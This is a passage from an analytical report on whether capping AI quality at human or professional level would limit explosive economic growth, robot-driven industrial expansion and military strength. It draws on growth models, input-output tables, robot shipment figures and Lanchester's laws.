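Trammell proposes an experiment that could measure the parallelization limit. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as finding more efficient ways to train NanoGPT, a small open-source language model. They would compare how much progress each group made in a fixed time. All the groups should start from the same version of the program. Otherwise, a large group might seem to do badly only because earlier groups had already found the easy improvements.

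If λ were 0.5, ten times as many agents would make progress about three times as fast. If the larger group did no better than the smaller one, the extra agents would be repeating one another's work or spending their time on coordination.

To find out what a quality cap does, the researchers would have to use the same model in every group, then change one thing at a time. Suppose 10,000 agents make no more progress than 1,000. If they speed up when they get more chips for their experiments, computing power was the bottleneck. If better coordination software helps, the team was badly organised. If neither helps but a more capable model does, the cap on quality is holding research back.

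A regulator could look for the same thing inside companies, but a slowdown alone would be weak evidence, because ideas get harder to find even when extra researchers are useful. A company could run a better test by taking half its AI researchers off a project for a few months and letting the rest use all the computing power the full group had for experiments. If the project continued at the same speed, the researchers taken off it had not been speeding it up.

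## Checking which bottlenecks would hold growth back

Extra workers can stop helping outside research too. A hospital with a million free diagnosticians would still treat only as many patients as its nurses and beds allowed. A *bottleneck task* is one that AI cannot do, or is not allowed to do, and that limits total output when everything else becomes abundant. Disagreement about such tasks explains much of the gap between growth forecasts. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) contrasts AI executives, who expect large effects within decades or even years, with economists who forecast in their papers that output will be only 4% higher by 2040.

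### When 95% of tasks become almost free

Suppose an economy's output depends on many tasks, each of which contributes something the others can't fully replace. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, combine the tasks like this:

*Y* = (Σ αᵢ × *Y*ᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

*Y*ᵢ is the amount of task *i* that people or machines do, αᵢ is its importance, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is below one, the exponent inside the brackets is negative. The term for a task in unlimited supply then shrinks to zero, and the remaining tasks determine output. If AI provides unlimited amounts of the tasks that make up a share *s* of costs, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

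(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

When *s* is 95%, output rises 20-fold if σ is 0.5, but only 3.6-fold if σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer.

This leaves out the people who used to do the other 95% of the work. If they all moved to the remaining 5%, those tasks would have 20 times as many workers. Erdil and Besiroglu allow for this, and assume that buildings and equipment move too. The multiplier becomes (1 / *f*)^(1/(1−σ)), where *f* is the share of tasks AI can't do. Here *f* is 5%, so the multiplier is 20 times larger than before.

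| Elasticity between tasks | Rise in output if nobody moves | Longest transition that averages 30% growth | Rise in output if everyone moves | Longest transition that averages 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.6-fold | 5 years | 72-fold | 16 years |
| 0.5 | 20-fold | 11 years | 400-fold | 23 years |

So growth could still be explosive for a decade or more even if a small share of tasks remains unautomated. But the gain from moving workers into those tasks happens only once. After everyone has moved, output can grow only as fast as people improve at the last 5% of tasks, and Jones and Tonetti put that improvement at 0.5% a year.

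The reply also fails if the displaced workers can't do the remaining tasks, perhaps because the work requires a medical licence or ten years of training. It fails if the scarce input is land or electricity, since more workers don't provide either. It is much weaker if few people did the automated tasks. Even if half the workforce did them, moving everyone to the remaining tasks would only double the labour available there.

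AI labour is also limited, but the tighter the bottleneck, the less it matters how many more AI workers a cap allows. If AI multiplied the work done on the automated tasks by ten and no workers changed tasks, output would rise 6.9-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, far short of the 20-fold rise that unlimited AI labour would bring. At an elasticity of 0.3, output would rise 3.5-fold, almost the maximum for that elasticity.

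Nobody has a good measurement of σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for a related quantity, the elasticity between capital and labour in the United States. That elasticity may be higher than σ because machines can take over tasks from people as well as help them.

### The case for slow growth

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electrification, the combustion engine and the internet. A desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, according to an essay by the economist Charles Jones summarised in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), but its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

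Jones and Tonetti's formula helps explain why. Software is about 2% of US output, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5. If AI instead did unlimited amounts of all cognitive work, which they put at a third of output, output would rise by about 19% at their preferred elasticity.

Jones and Tonetti also find that most past growth came from giving machines new tasks. If American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the ones they already did, the country would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. A quality cap that kept AI from taking on new tasks might slow growth in the same way, but a cap that let AI match professionals at every task would not. The 87% figure is uncertain because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks businesses had automated each year. At an elasticity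 of 0.1, the loss falls to 57%.

Unlike the software example, their simulations let workers move between tasks. If AI continues past patterns of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise expects large gains only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links, the scarce steps that limit a whole process.

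In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor objects that the elasticity stops mattering once robots can do the tasks left to people. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical human worker by about 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040, and also notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. This criticism of the data is fair, but the robot forecast is mostly an extrapolation from AI's progress at mental work.

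Some earlier forecasts were lower still. Jones and Tonetti recount that in 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his choices and estimated 0.7 points. Both estimates came before AI agents could do much of the research and freelance work they do now, so they are useful mainly as a record of what economists expected.

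In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond criticises the models that predict explosive growth. In these models, growth stays steady only if doubling all machines and AI workers exactly doubles output. If output rises by slightly less than that, growth eventually fades, and if it rises by slightly more, output grows towards infinity. Hammond also doubts that increasing returns in one business add up across an economy. A pizzeria may keep getting better at making pizza, but customers eventually want hamburgers, and ideas about pizza may not help with those.

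Hammond is right that these models are a poor guide to the distant future, but their sensitivity matters less over the first decade or two. In the worked example with fixed technology, scarce land slowed growth only slightly at first.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a different conclusion about bottlenecks by separating work that must expand for the economy to keep growing from work that can stay fixed. The first kind, "bottleneck" work, probably includes energy production and logistics. The second, "supplementary" work, perhaps includes hospitality and live entertainment. In Restrepo's model, AI can do anything people do if it has enough computing power. It eventually takes over all the bottleneck work, and output then grows as fast as computing power. If AI also does the research, output grows faster than computing power, but not without limit.

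This result doesn't require AI to be better than people, so it could hold under a quality cap set at professional level. Economic growth would then depend on how fast computing power grows, which a quality cap doesn't limit. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, reply that the model's only inputs are labour and computing power, so scarce materials could still limit growth.

### Fast growth from partial automation

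Other models produce rapid growth well before AI can automate every task in the economy. One is GATE, Epoch AI's simulation of how investment in computing power leads to automation, which then pays for more investment.

Epoch AI also estimated the effect of automating only remote work, which AI could do without robots. It used a language model to classify the tasks in a US database of occupations, and found that people could do 34% of them remotely. It then assumed that AI increased the number of remote workers by a factor of 100 to 1,000 and that half of the displaced people moved to other tasks. Output would roughly double at an elasticity of 0.5 and rise more than tenfold at an elasticity of 10. Over a decade, growth would average about 7% a year in the first case and more than 25% a year in the second.

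The lower estimate is closer to Jones and Tonetti's than it looks. If AI does unlimited amounts of a third of all work and no displaced workers change jobs, their formula gives a rise in output of 19% at an elasticity of 0.3 and 50% at 0.5. If half the displaced workers do change jobs, the rise at 0.5 becomes 88%. Most of the gap between a modest gain and a doubling comes from the assumed elasticity and whether people can change jobs.

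The tenfold estimate is harder to defend. It relies partly on evidence from the pandemic, when roughly a third of US workers switched to remote work and output fell by 9.2%, less than many economists had expected. Epoch AI takes this as evidence that remote tasks can easily replace in-person ones. But many of those workers were doing the same job from home, so the fall may have been small only because much office work never required an office. Epoch AI acknowledges this possibility and replies that a larger share of remote work would also give AI more to automate, which supports a large gain but not an elasticity of 10.

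### Nine objections to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine arguments against explosive growth and judge each one unlikely or very unlikely to prevent it. They still give explosive growth only about even odds. The small chances that each obstacle prevents it can add up to a large one. Some of the obstacles would also be serious at the same time, because they all depend on tasks being poor substitutes for one another.

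An obstacle can delay growth, slow it or limit how far it goes, and these have very different consequences for a cap. If growth starts ten years late and then runs at 30% a year, people get ten more years to prepare for the same upheaval.

| Objection | Erdil and Besiroglu's verdict | Main effect | Would a quality cap make it worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Unlikely | Later start, or a lower final level if a ban lasts | Only if the cap keeps AI out of some jobs |
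| Scarce land, energy or capital | Unlikely | Lower final level, or slower growth if building takes too long | No |
| Slow automation | Unlikely | Slower growth | Yes, if AI stays worse than people at some tasks |
| AI that people can't trust | Unlikely | Lower final level | No, it might help |
| Harder research | Very unlikely | Slower growth | Yes |
| Growth that statistics miss | Unlikely | Lower measured growth only | No |
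| Preference for human services | Very unlikely | Lower final level | No |
| Earlier inventions didn't speed up growth | Very unlikely | None directly, but a reason for doubt | No |
| Physical limits | Very unlikely | Lower final level, in the distant future | No |

**Regulation.** A temporary ban mostly delays growth. A permanent rule requiring human judges or doctors would lower the final level of output, because their work would remain a bottleneck. Erdil and Besiroglu expect restrictions on AI to leak, as nuclear arms control has, because AI would bring so much wealth and military strength. They compare such restrictions to England's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating and restricting machinery exports from the 1780s to the 1840s. Smugglers got both out anyway. But large data centres are harder to smuggle than blueprints, so restrictions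 on AI might last longer, at least until AI becomes cheap to train and run.

**Slow adoption.** If businesses adopt AI slowly, the same gain in output is spread over more years, so annual growth is lower. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's examples, output rises 10,000-fold, which averages 12% a year over 80 years or 30% a year over 35. They think the transition would take 30 to 40 years at most, so growth in a transition near the upper end of that range could average slightly less than the explosive rate. But growth would probably be fastest near the end, because automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks.

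The evidence on adoption is mixed. Jones notes that electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do. It found that people would remain cheaper for decades even if automation costs halved every year. Other uses are spreading quickly. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports a survey in which one in five US workers said AI now does work they once gave to a colleague or contractor. A quality cap would do little to slow adoption where cost is the obstacle, because AI of a fixed quality keeps getting cheaper.

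**Consumer demand.** People may always prefer human therapists, teachers or athletes. Erdil and Besiroglu think this applies to 5 to 10% of today's tasks, and use an elasticity of 0.7 for consumers' tastes. On these assumptions, output could still rise 1,000- to 10,000-fold before the preference held it back. Hammond argues more broadly that rich people run out of time to enjoy what they buy. A collector with dozens of cars, for example, can drive only one at a time. This limit on time could considerably lower the final level of consumption, but it would do little to restrain a government that wants more weapons or chips.

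**Energy and land.** Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the Earth receives about 1,000 times as much energy from the sun as people use, and that towns and cities cover only 1.5% of habitable land. With no gains in efficiency, there would therefore be enough land for output to grow by a factor of somewhat less than 100. Growing 100-fold at 30% a year takes about 17 and a half years, so these limits affect how far growth goes more than how fast it starts. Minerals and the time needed to build power stations and factories could slow growth sooner. China's economy has sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached about 15%, half the explosive rate of 30%, though without AI to help with the building.

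**Trust in AI.** AI that invents facts or ignores instructions would leave people with more of the work. Erdil and Besiroglu's pessimistic case assumes that people still do 25% of tasks and that the elasticity is one third. Output would then rise eightfold if everyone moved to those tasks. Over a decade, that is growth of 23% a year, which is not quite explosive. A quality cap might ease this bottleneck, since businesses would presumably give more work to AI that they could understand and correct.

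The remaining objections matter less for a cap. Technological progress would slow if research became harder, but Erdil and Besiroglu reply that growth could still be explosive if AI workers were cheap enough. They answer the objection about earlier inventions by arguing that none of them let investors increase the supply of labour itself.

### Bottlenecks that a quality cap would add

Scarce land, existing laws and consumers' tastes would restrain growth with or without a quality cap. The cap adds a bottleneck only if it keeps AI from doing work the economy needs. People do all the work in today's economy that machines don't, so AI capped at the level of the best professionals might still be able to do all of it.

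A cap at the level of the median person would leave surgery, engineering and much legal work to people. If the cap raised the share of tasks that AI couldn't do from 5% to 25%, then at an elasticity of 0.5 the largest possible rise in output would fall from 400-fold to 16-fold if all displaced workers moved to those tasks, and from 20-fold to fourfold if none did. The case where none move is more realistic here, because most displaced workers could not quickly become surgeons. A fourfold rise over ten years is growth of about 15% a year, which is very fast but half the explosive rate.

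A quality cap could also prolong bottlenecks it didn't create. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that greater problem-solving ability would make many obstacles easier to get around. An AI more capable than any engineer might soon find a cheap way to give robots dexterous hands, while capped researchers might need years, especially if only a limited number can usefully work on the problem at once. This is a good economic argument for a quality cap, but only as a way to delay growth, because capped workers can use the solution as well as anyone once someone finds it.

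Slow growth wouldn't make capped AI safe. Jones points out that weak links can delay AI's benefits while bringing its harms sooner, because damage to one link can stop the whole chain. A criminal who used AI to disable a payment system could do enormous damage even in an economy growing at 2%.

### Signs that a bottleneck is binding

Rising pay for the tasks left to people is a useful sign of a bottleneck, because scarce things become expensive. Jones gives the example of radiologists, who are more numerous and better paid than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested that hospitals should stop training them. Radiologists do much more than read scans, and automating part of a job can make the rest more valuable. In Restrepo's model, such a pay premium disappears suddenly if AI learns to do the last of an occupation's essential tasks while computing power is plentiful.

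An assessor should check whether pay for the remaining human tasks is rising faster than pay in general, because wages tend to rise in every job as a country gets richer. Hammond notes that baristas in Washington earn about $17 an hour, compared with typical wages of $2 to $3 in India, even though machines can already pour coffee.

AI's share of total spending is another sign of whether other inputs are holding output back. Epoch AI's article on remote work contrasts farming, which shrank to 1 or 2% of the US economy as machines took over, with textiles, which became a larger part of the British economy after mechanisation. If AI keeps getting cheaper and its share falls, as farming's did, other inputs are probably the bottleneck.

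So far AI looks more like textiles. Investment in data centres, hardware and networking rose from 0.7% to 1.4% of US output by early 2026, according to Epoch AI. But companies are building for demand they expect later, so the share could still fall. Jones reports that computers' share of US output has declined even though computers are now everywhere.

A regulator could find out whether the quality cap is the bottleneck by testing an uncapped model, under controlled conditions, on the tasks of an occupation where pay is rising unusually fast. If the uncapped model can do the work and the capped ones can't, the cap is holding output back. If the capped models can do it too, the obstacle is more likely to be a law, a shortage of equipment or customers who want a person to do the work.

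## Following the growth into factories and robots

Living standards and military strength depend on how much an economy can physically build, so physical production needs its own estimate. In an *industrial explosion*, physical production accelerates as automated factories and robots build more factories and robots.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, made the estimate that best fits a capped world. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he assumes that AI can do the work people do at a competitive cost, but that nobody invents further technology and AI never becomes superintelligent. Everything in this calculation would still be possible if AI quality were capped at the level of skilled professionals.

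### What every industry buys from every other

Binder starts from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, lists electricity, ore and machining. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was off by only a couple of percentage points. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry holds.

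If robots can staff the factories, an economy can put its output back into building more capacity, and its growth depends on how fast the whole system can copy itself. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the maximum rate. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) formally defines it as the largest growth factor at which the output of every good is at least that many times the amount used as input. The scarcest good limits growth, because extra steel is useless without machines to shape it.

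Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines, robots do all the work, and nothing wears out:

- A machine in a steel mill makes 10 tonnes of steel a year.
- A machine in a machine works makes 2 new machines a year, and each new machine uses 5 tonnes of steel.

To produce one new machine a year, the economy needs half a machine in the machine works. It also needs 5 tonnes of steel, which takes half a machine in the steel mill. So:

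maximum growth = 1 new machine a year / (0.5 + 0.5) machines in use = 100% a year

The economy can double every year if it keeps equal numbers of machines in the two industries. If a tenth of the machines wore out each year, annual growth would fall from 100% to 90%. If people used half the new machines to make consumer goods, growth would fall to 50%.

Suppose the economy starts with 90 machines in steel mills and only 10 in machine works, and can't convert one kind to the other. In the first year the machine works produce 20 machines, so the economy grows by 20%. If all 20 join the machine works, the 30 machines there produce 60 more in the second year, and the economy grows by 50%. In the third year the 90 machines there produce 180, which uses all the available steel, and the economy grows by 100%. It has to build up the industry it is short of before it can grow at its maximum rate.

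### A doubling about every year

Binder does the same calculation for 402 American industries, using tables from 2017. A fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for the time it takes to build things. If people reinvested only half of the output, it would double every 20 months.

Today's economy reinvests far less, as it lacks the workers to staff many more factories. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. According to Binder's series of articles, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, machinery would rise from about 1% of output to 17% in the fastest-growing economy, and construction from 5% to nearly 20%.

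The series also shows how each complication lengthens the doubling time. Each row below adds one to those above it.

| Included in the calculation | Doubling time at today's factory hours | Doubling time with factories running around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 months | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 15 months | 11 months |
| Twice as much equipment for mining and fuel | 16 months | 12 months |
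| Construction delays | 18 months | 14 months |
| Consumption of roughly half the output | 36 months | 26 months |

Binder's August article adds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth. The series contradicts this. With both costs ten times higher and no other complications, the doubling time rises from 11 months to 18 if factories run around the clock, and from 15 months to 25 at today's hours. That is a large slowdown, although output would still grow by almost 40% a year with a 25-month doubling time.

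The higher costs deserve some weight because the central estimate for computing is low, at about $3,300 of data-centre equipment for each full-time worker replaced. The figure was $12,000 in the earlier example of agents running on today's chips. A quality cap could raise the cost further if it required designs that people can understand but that use chips less efficiently.

### The slow first doubling

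The United States today resembles the economy with too few machine works. It has plenty of shops, houses and offices but makes few machine tools and almost no robots. Binder therefore expects electricity generation, a rough measure of the whole physical economy, to take about four years to double after full automation becomes possible, then two years to double again. That is growth of about 19% a year, then 41%, so on this measure growth would not be explosive until the second doubling.

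Machinery and metals could double within months because they start from a small base. Electricity takes longer to double because it is already a large industry and power stations need a lot of equipment.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* tests how much the timing depends on the investment rate and the delay before new equipment becomes useful. If half of output is invested and the delay is six months, electricity doubles in 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. If only 30% is invested and the delay is a year, the first doubling takes just under seven years. Investing more than about 70% hardly helps, because the industries that make equipment can't expand any faster. Scrapping old buildings and machines for parts would save a few months at most.

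These figures describe the best possible plan. The planner in the model knows which industries will run short and invests in them in time, whereas real investors will sometimes build too many robot factories and too few power stations. But the explosion can happen without the whole country taking part. In a simpler version of the model, investors who put 0.1% of national output a year into self-copying factories would double total output in about twelve years. If they invested 13%, roughly the share of output Americans now spend on new buildings and equipment, it would take about five years.

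### From directed workers to very small machines

A year earlier, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) described in *The Industrial Explosion* how physical production might speed up in three stages. They call their work a "rough research note" and are less confident in its methods than usual.

**AI-directed human labour** comes before capable robots. People would still do the physical work, wearing cameras and microphones so that AI could watch and advise them. AI would also plan production across whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar get a roughly tenfold gain by multiplying three smaller ones. Workers become about twice as productive because AI brings most of them closer to the level of the best, organisations become three times as productive because they are better run, and the number of manual workers doubles as people leave office jobs that AI has taken over.

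A tenfold gain is probably too high. Under the production function used earlier, doubling the number of workers without adding machines raises output by only about 57%. The gain from better-run firms is also doubtful, since some firms look more productive only because they charge higher prices or have better locations. Using a narrower measure, the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that plants near the top of their industry produce about 50% more than average from the same inputs, and that AI could plausibly close only a third of the gap. Together, these two changes reduce the tenfold gain to less than fourfold. That would still be an enormous increase, but it could happen only once.

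**Autonomous robot factories** would then replace people in physical work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways that the number of robots could double in about a year at first. One estimate starts from the fact that American manufacturers produce about half the value of their buildings and equipment each year, so factories would take about two years to reproduce themselves. They reduce this to a year or less, mainly because very capable AI would run the factories better.

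The other method is to calculate how soon a robot would pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that did the work of six people earning $40,000 a year would earn back its cost in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to between one and two years to allow for building the factories, then halve it because AI would replace the office staff whose wages are part of a robot's cost. Their appendix ends with a more cautious estimate of "a few years".

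Payback calculations can easily be too optimistic. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot replaces labour at $30 an hour around the clock, so it pays for itself in six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly assumes that a robot doing a $50,000-a-year job would return at least $250,000 a year. But once there are millions of robots, their work will sell for far less than a person's wage today. Payback time is therefore a better guide to how eagerly companies would buy the first robots than to how fast an economy full of them would grow.

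**Very small machines**, or nanotechnology, could eventually bring the doubling time down to days or weeks. Davidson and Hadshar take this range from animals, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. These animals are complicated and still copy themselves quickly, but unlike an industrial economy, they don't have to build chip factories.

They check the range by extrapolating how costs fall as an industry gains experience. If robots used 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth and each needed as much power as a human body, there could be 100 trillion of them, about a billion times the number of humanoids built by 2025. Depending on how fast costs fall during that expansion, the doubling time would drop from a year to a few days, a few hours or less than a second. No factory could copy itself in under a second, so the cost trends must stop holding at some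 point.

### How much of this needs better-than-human minds

A cap at professional level would allow most of the first two stages. An experienced human supervisor can already coach a machinist, and AI of the same ability could coach every machinist at once. Robot factories need AI only skilled enough to replace the people who now build and run factories.

A cap makes the one-year doubling time less certain. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that "superhumanly smart and motivated AIs" running the factories could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Without that gain, their comparison of output with equipment gives a doubling time of about two years. Binder's estimate doesn't depend on superhuman AI, because it is based on the methods of ordinary American factories.

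Growth could also accelerate somewhat beyond that without new inventions. The third part of Binder's series covers methods companies have already used that would make sense if labour were almost free. Factories could do without offices and car parks, use cheap equipment that wears out quickly, and return to methods from as early as 1947 that needed more workers but fewer machines. The central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months. This is more speculative than the one-year figure, partly because the tables don't show whether a plant could combine the savings, but none of the changes requires more intelligence than a good engineer has.

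The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers whether the electricity supply could double in weeks. An energy system built with today's solar panels takes more than a year to produce as much energy as it took to build. A much lighter system of thin plastic panels and iron batteries might let the energy supply double in ten days to a month. That design assumes decades of engineering advances, though, and chip and robot factories might still limit the economy's growth.

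A quality cap would probably slow those advances, though it is hard to say by how much. The battery design, for example, relies on a catalyst that has to last a year, but engineers have so far shown it working for only hundreds of hours. Running a million more batteries wouldn't make a one-year test finish sooner, and capped researchers would probably need more rounds of testing than a better-than-human chemist.

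| Stage | Estimated speed | Effect of a cap at professional level |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | One-time gain of up to tenfold | Small, unless much of the gain comes from beating the best human workers |
| Robot factories using today's methods | Doubling in one to two years | Small |
| Robot factories using the best existing methods | Doubling in four to eight months | Small to moderate |
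| Very small or very light machines | Doubling in days or weeks | Potentially a long delay |

The cap therefore helps most against the fastest growth, which would leave people the least time to react. But an economy that doubled every year would be 32 times as large after five years, so much of the upheaval could be over before the cap made a difference.

### Whether capable minds bring capable robots

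These estimates all assume that AI able to do office work can soon do physical work too. Binder argues that remote jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering already require most of the necessary skills, including spatial reasoning and real-time control. People have also used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and more recently to perform surgery. If a person can do a job through a machine, the hardware is already good enough, and all that's missing is AI able to control it.

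This argument is good for AI that can do every remote job, but a regulator might define "human level" much more loosely. An AI could match professionals at law, accounting and programming and still be unable to fit a cable into a crowded engine. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to take on physical work later because records of it are scarce and expensive to collect, whereas the internet is full of text. Remote control is also weaker evidence about ordinary factory work than about surgery or handling nuclear waste, where slow and costly machines are acceptable.

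Hands are a particular problem. According to Denain and Rivière's study for Epoch AI, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), Tesla's current Optimus robot has about 50 actuators (motors and similar moving parts) in each hand. But they note that better software has often made up for simple hardware, and that warehouses and light manufacturing don't need fully dexterous hands. Binder points out that people with split-hook artificial hands can farm and weld. Robots with fairly crude hands could probably do a large part of industrial work, but the last few jobs on a production line could take much longer to automate. Displaced workers could do some of those jobs in the meantime, as in the earlier discussion of bottlenecks.

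A regulator would also have to decide whether the cap covers bodies as well as minds. Industrial robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, so a literal task-by-task cap would forbid machines that factories already use. If the regulator exempted those machines, a mind of human quality could control a body much better than a human's at welding or lifting.

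### Parts, minerals and permits

The scarcest robot parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world's output would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think manufacturers could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. New factories take at best six to nine months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries, though refitting a car plant is quicker.

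Binder's model reaches about 20 million robots in its fourth year, which is plausible only towards the upper end of that range. However, Denain and Rivière assume that people run the expansion, and they don't account for robots building other robots.

Materials can be scarce for political reasons too. The Next Web's *The hardest problem in physical AI may be the magnet* reports that actuators make up 40 to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts and that China refines about 90% of the rare earth magnets inside them. A country cut off from those magnets would have to redesign its motors or build its own refineries before it could expand quickly.

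Chip supply could also slow this growth. One reader of Binder's series argued that the most advanced chip factories would be very hard to double every year. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment the economy needs, but had not studied the problem in detail. A shortage of a small industry's products can still stop a large industry, as the shortage of fast memory already shows. A shortage of AI workers to control the robots is less likely. Even Bloc B, with 20 million AI workers, could direct as many robots as Binder expects in the fourth year, though it would have none left for other work.

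Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its costs would have little effect on growth. Copper is probably the most constraining metal. Its ores contained about 2% copper in 1900, compared with about 0.5% today. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that each tonne would need twice as much mining equipment in an economy five times as large, and 3.3 times as much in one ten times as large. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical equipment, though this would require somewhat thicker cables and larger motors.

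Oil would run out much sooner. A fivefold expansion using today's methods would take 2.5 to 3.5 trillion barrels, and only about 1.5 trillion remain. Coal and gas would last longer, but burning that much of them would severely damage the climate. Binder expects that switching to solar and nuclear power would make the doubling time closer to two years than one. The solar estimate in the series is somewhat optimistic because it includes only four hours of battery storage, which Binder agrees is not enough.

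The four-to-eight-month estimate assumes that permits take no time. Slow approval would delay the start, but it might not reduce growth much afterwards, because a company that expects to keep building can apply years ahead. A government could slow growth more by limiting how many factories and power stations it approves. Like Erdil and Besiroglu, Binder expects such limits to be only partly effective, in this case because construction could move to a neighbouring state or country.

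None of this shows how likely an industrial explosion is. A reader who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), made this criticism and thought the analysis showed only that such an explosion is possible. The criticism is fair, because the tables are good evidence about how fast factories could reproduce themselves but contain no information about when robots will be able to staff them or whether governments will allow it.

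### Robots in 2026 and signs to watch

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots companies are shipping. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists one count of 19,100 worldwide, another of more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry group's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of another Chinese industry body put China's shipments above 40,000.

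Different definitions may explain part of the gap. The manufacturer Unitree has built about 18,000 humanoids in total, but that count excludes its wheeled models (Gasgoo, *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date*, 2026). Morgan Stanley has also nearly doubled its forecast for China this year, from 28,000 (Liao, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*, 2026).

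Even the highest count is far below Binder's tens of millions. If companies ship 80,000 humanoids this year, they would need seven more doublings to reach 10 million a year. That would take three and a half years if shipments keep doubling every six months, as they have recently, or seven years if they double once a year. Denain and Rivière think the recent pace is misleading, because most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity rather than useful work. Output of ordinary robotic arms, which do plenty of useful work, has been doubling only about every eight years.

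Prices are already close to what the growth models need, at least for small robots. Binder reports that Unitree's child-sized G1 costs about $13,500 and that Tesla is aiming for $20,000 for the full-sized Optimus. Todd earlier estimated, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, that a typical robot cost about $100,000 and that the cost would fall by around 20% with each doubling of production. On that trend, seven doublings would bring it to $21,000. For now, ability matters more than price, because a cheap robot that can't do a job is worth little to a factory.

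The most informative early sign would be factories ordering more robots after a trial. Chinese manufacturers have put humanoids on trial production lines, and Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, reports that industrial use is growing. It would also help to know how many hours the robots work without a person controlling or rescuing them. If a robot does well under remote control but badly by itself, the obstacle is the AI, whereas if it does badly both ways, the obstacle is the hardware.

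Once robots are useful, signs of growth should spread to the industries that supply them. Binder expects investors to bid up the price of machinery and construction work at first, so prices for machine tools and precision reducers could rise even while robots get cheaper. Machinery's share of national output would climb well above its present 1%. Electricity would be a late sign, because power stations are among the slowest things to build.

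## Translating numbers into military power

An automated economy could multiply its output of weapons, but doubling an army's weapons could make it four times as strong or hardly stronger at all, depending on how the two sides fight. A quality cap would hold armed forces back only where they need something that no number of human-quality AI workers can supply.

### Lanchester's laws

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how numbers and quality combine in battle. Suppose two sides have *A* and *B* weapons, and each weapon destroys *a* or *b* enemy weapons a day. If everyone can see and aim at the enemy, then:

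A's daily losses = *b* × *B*

B's daily losses = *a* × *A*

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant throughout the battle. The side with more quality × numbers² therefore wins, a result called the *square law*. Extra weapons help both by destroying the enemy faster and by giving it more targets to deal with.

The *linear law* applies when both sides fire blindly into an area. A larger force gets hit more often because more shells land on something. That cancels one of the two benefits, so strength is only quality × numbers. The same law covers fighting in a narrow pass, where each soldier can face only one opponent at a time.

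The two laws can give opposite results for the same forces. Here one side has twice as many weapons and the other has weapons three times as good:

| Law | 200 ordinary weapons | 100 weapons three times as good | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square (aimed fire) | 1 × 200² = 40,000 | 3 × 100² = 30,000 | Larger force wins with 100 left |
| Linear (unaimed fire) | 1 × 200 = 200 | 3 × 100 = 300 | Better force wins with 33 left |

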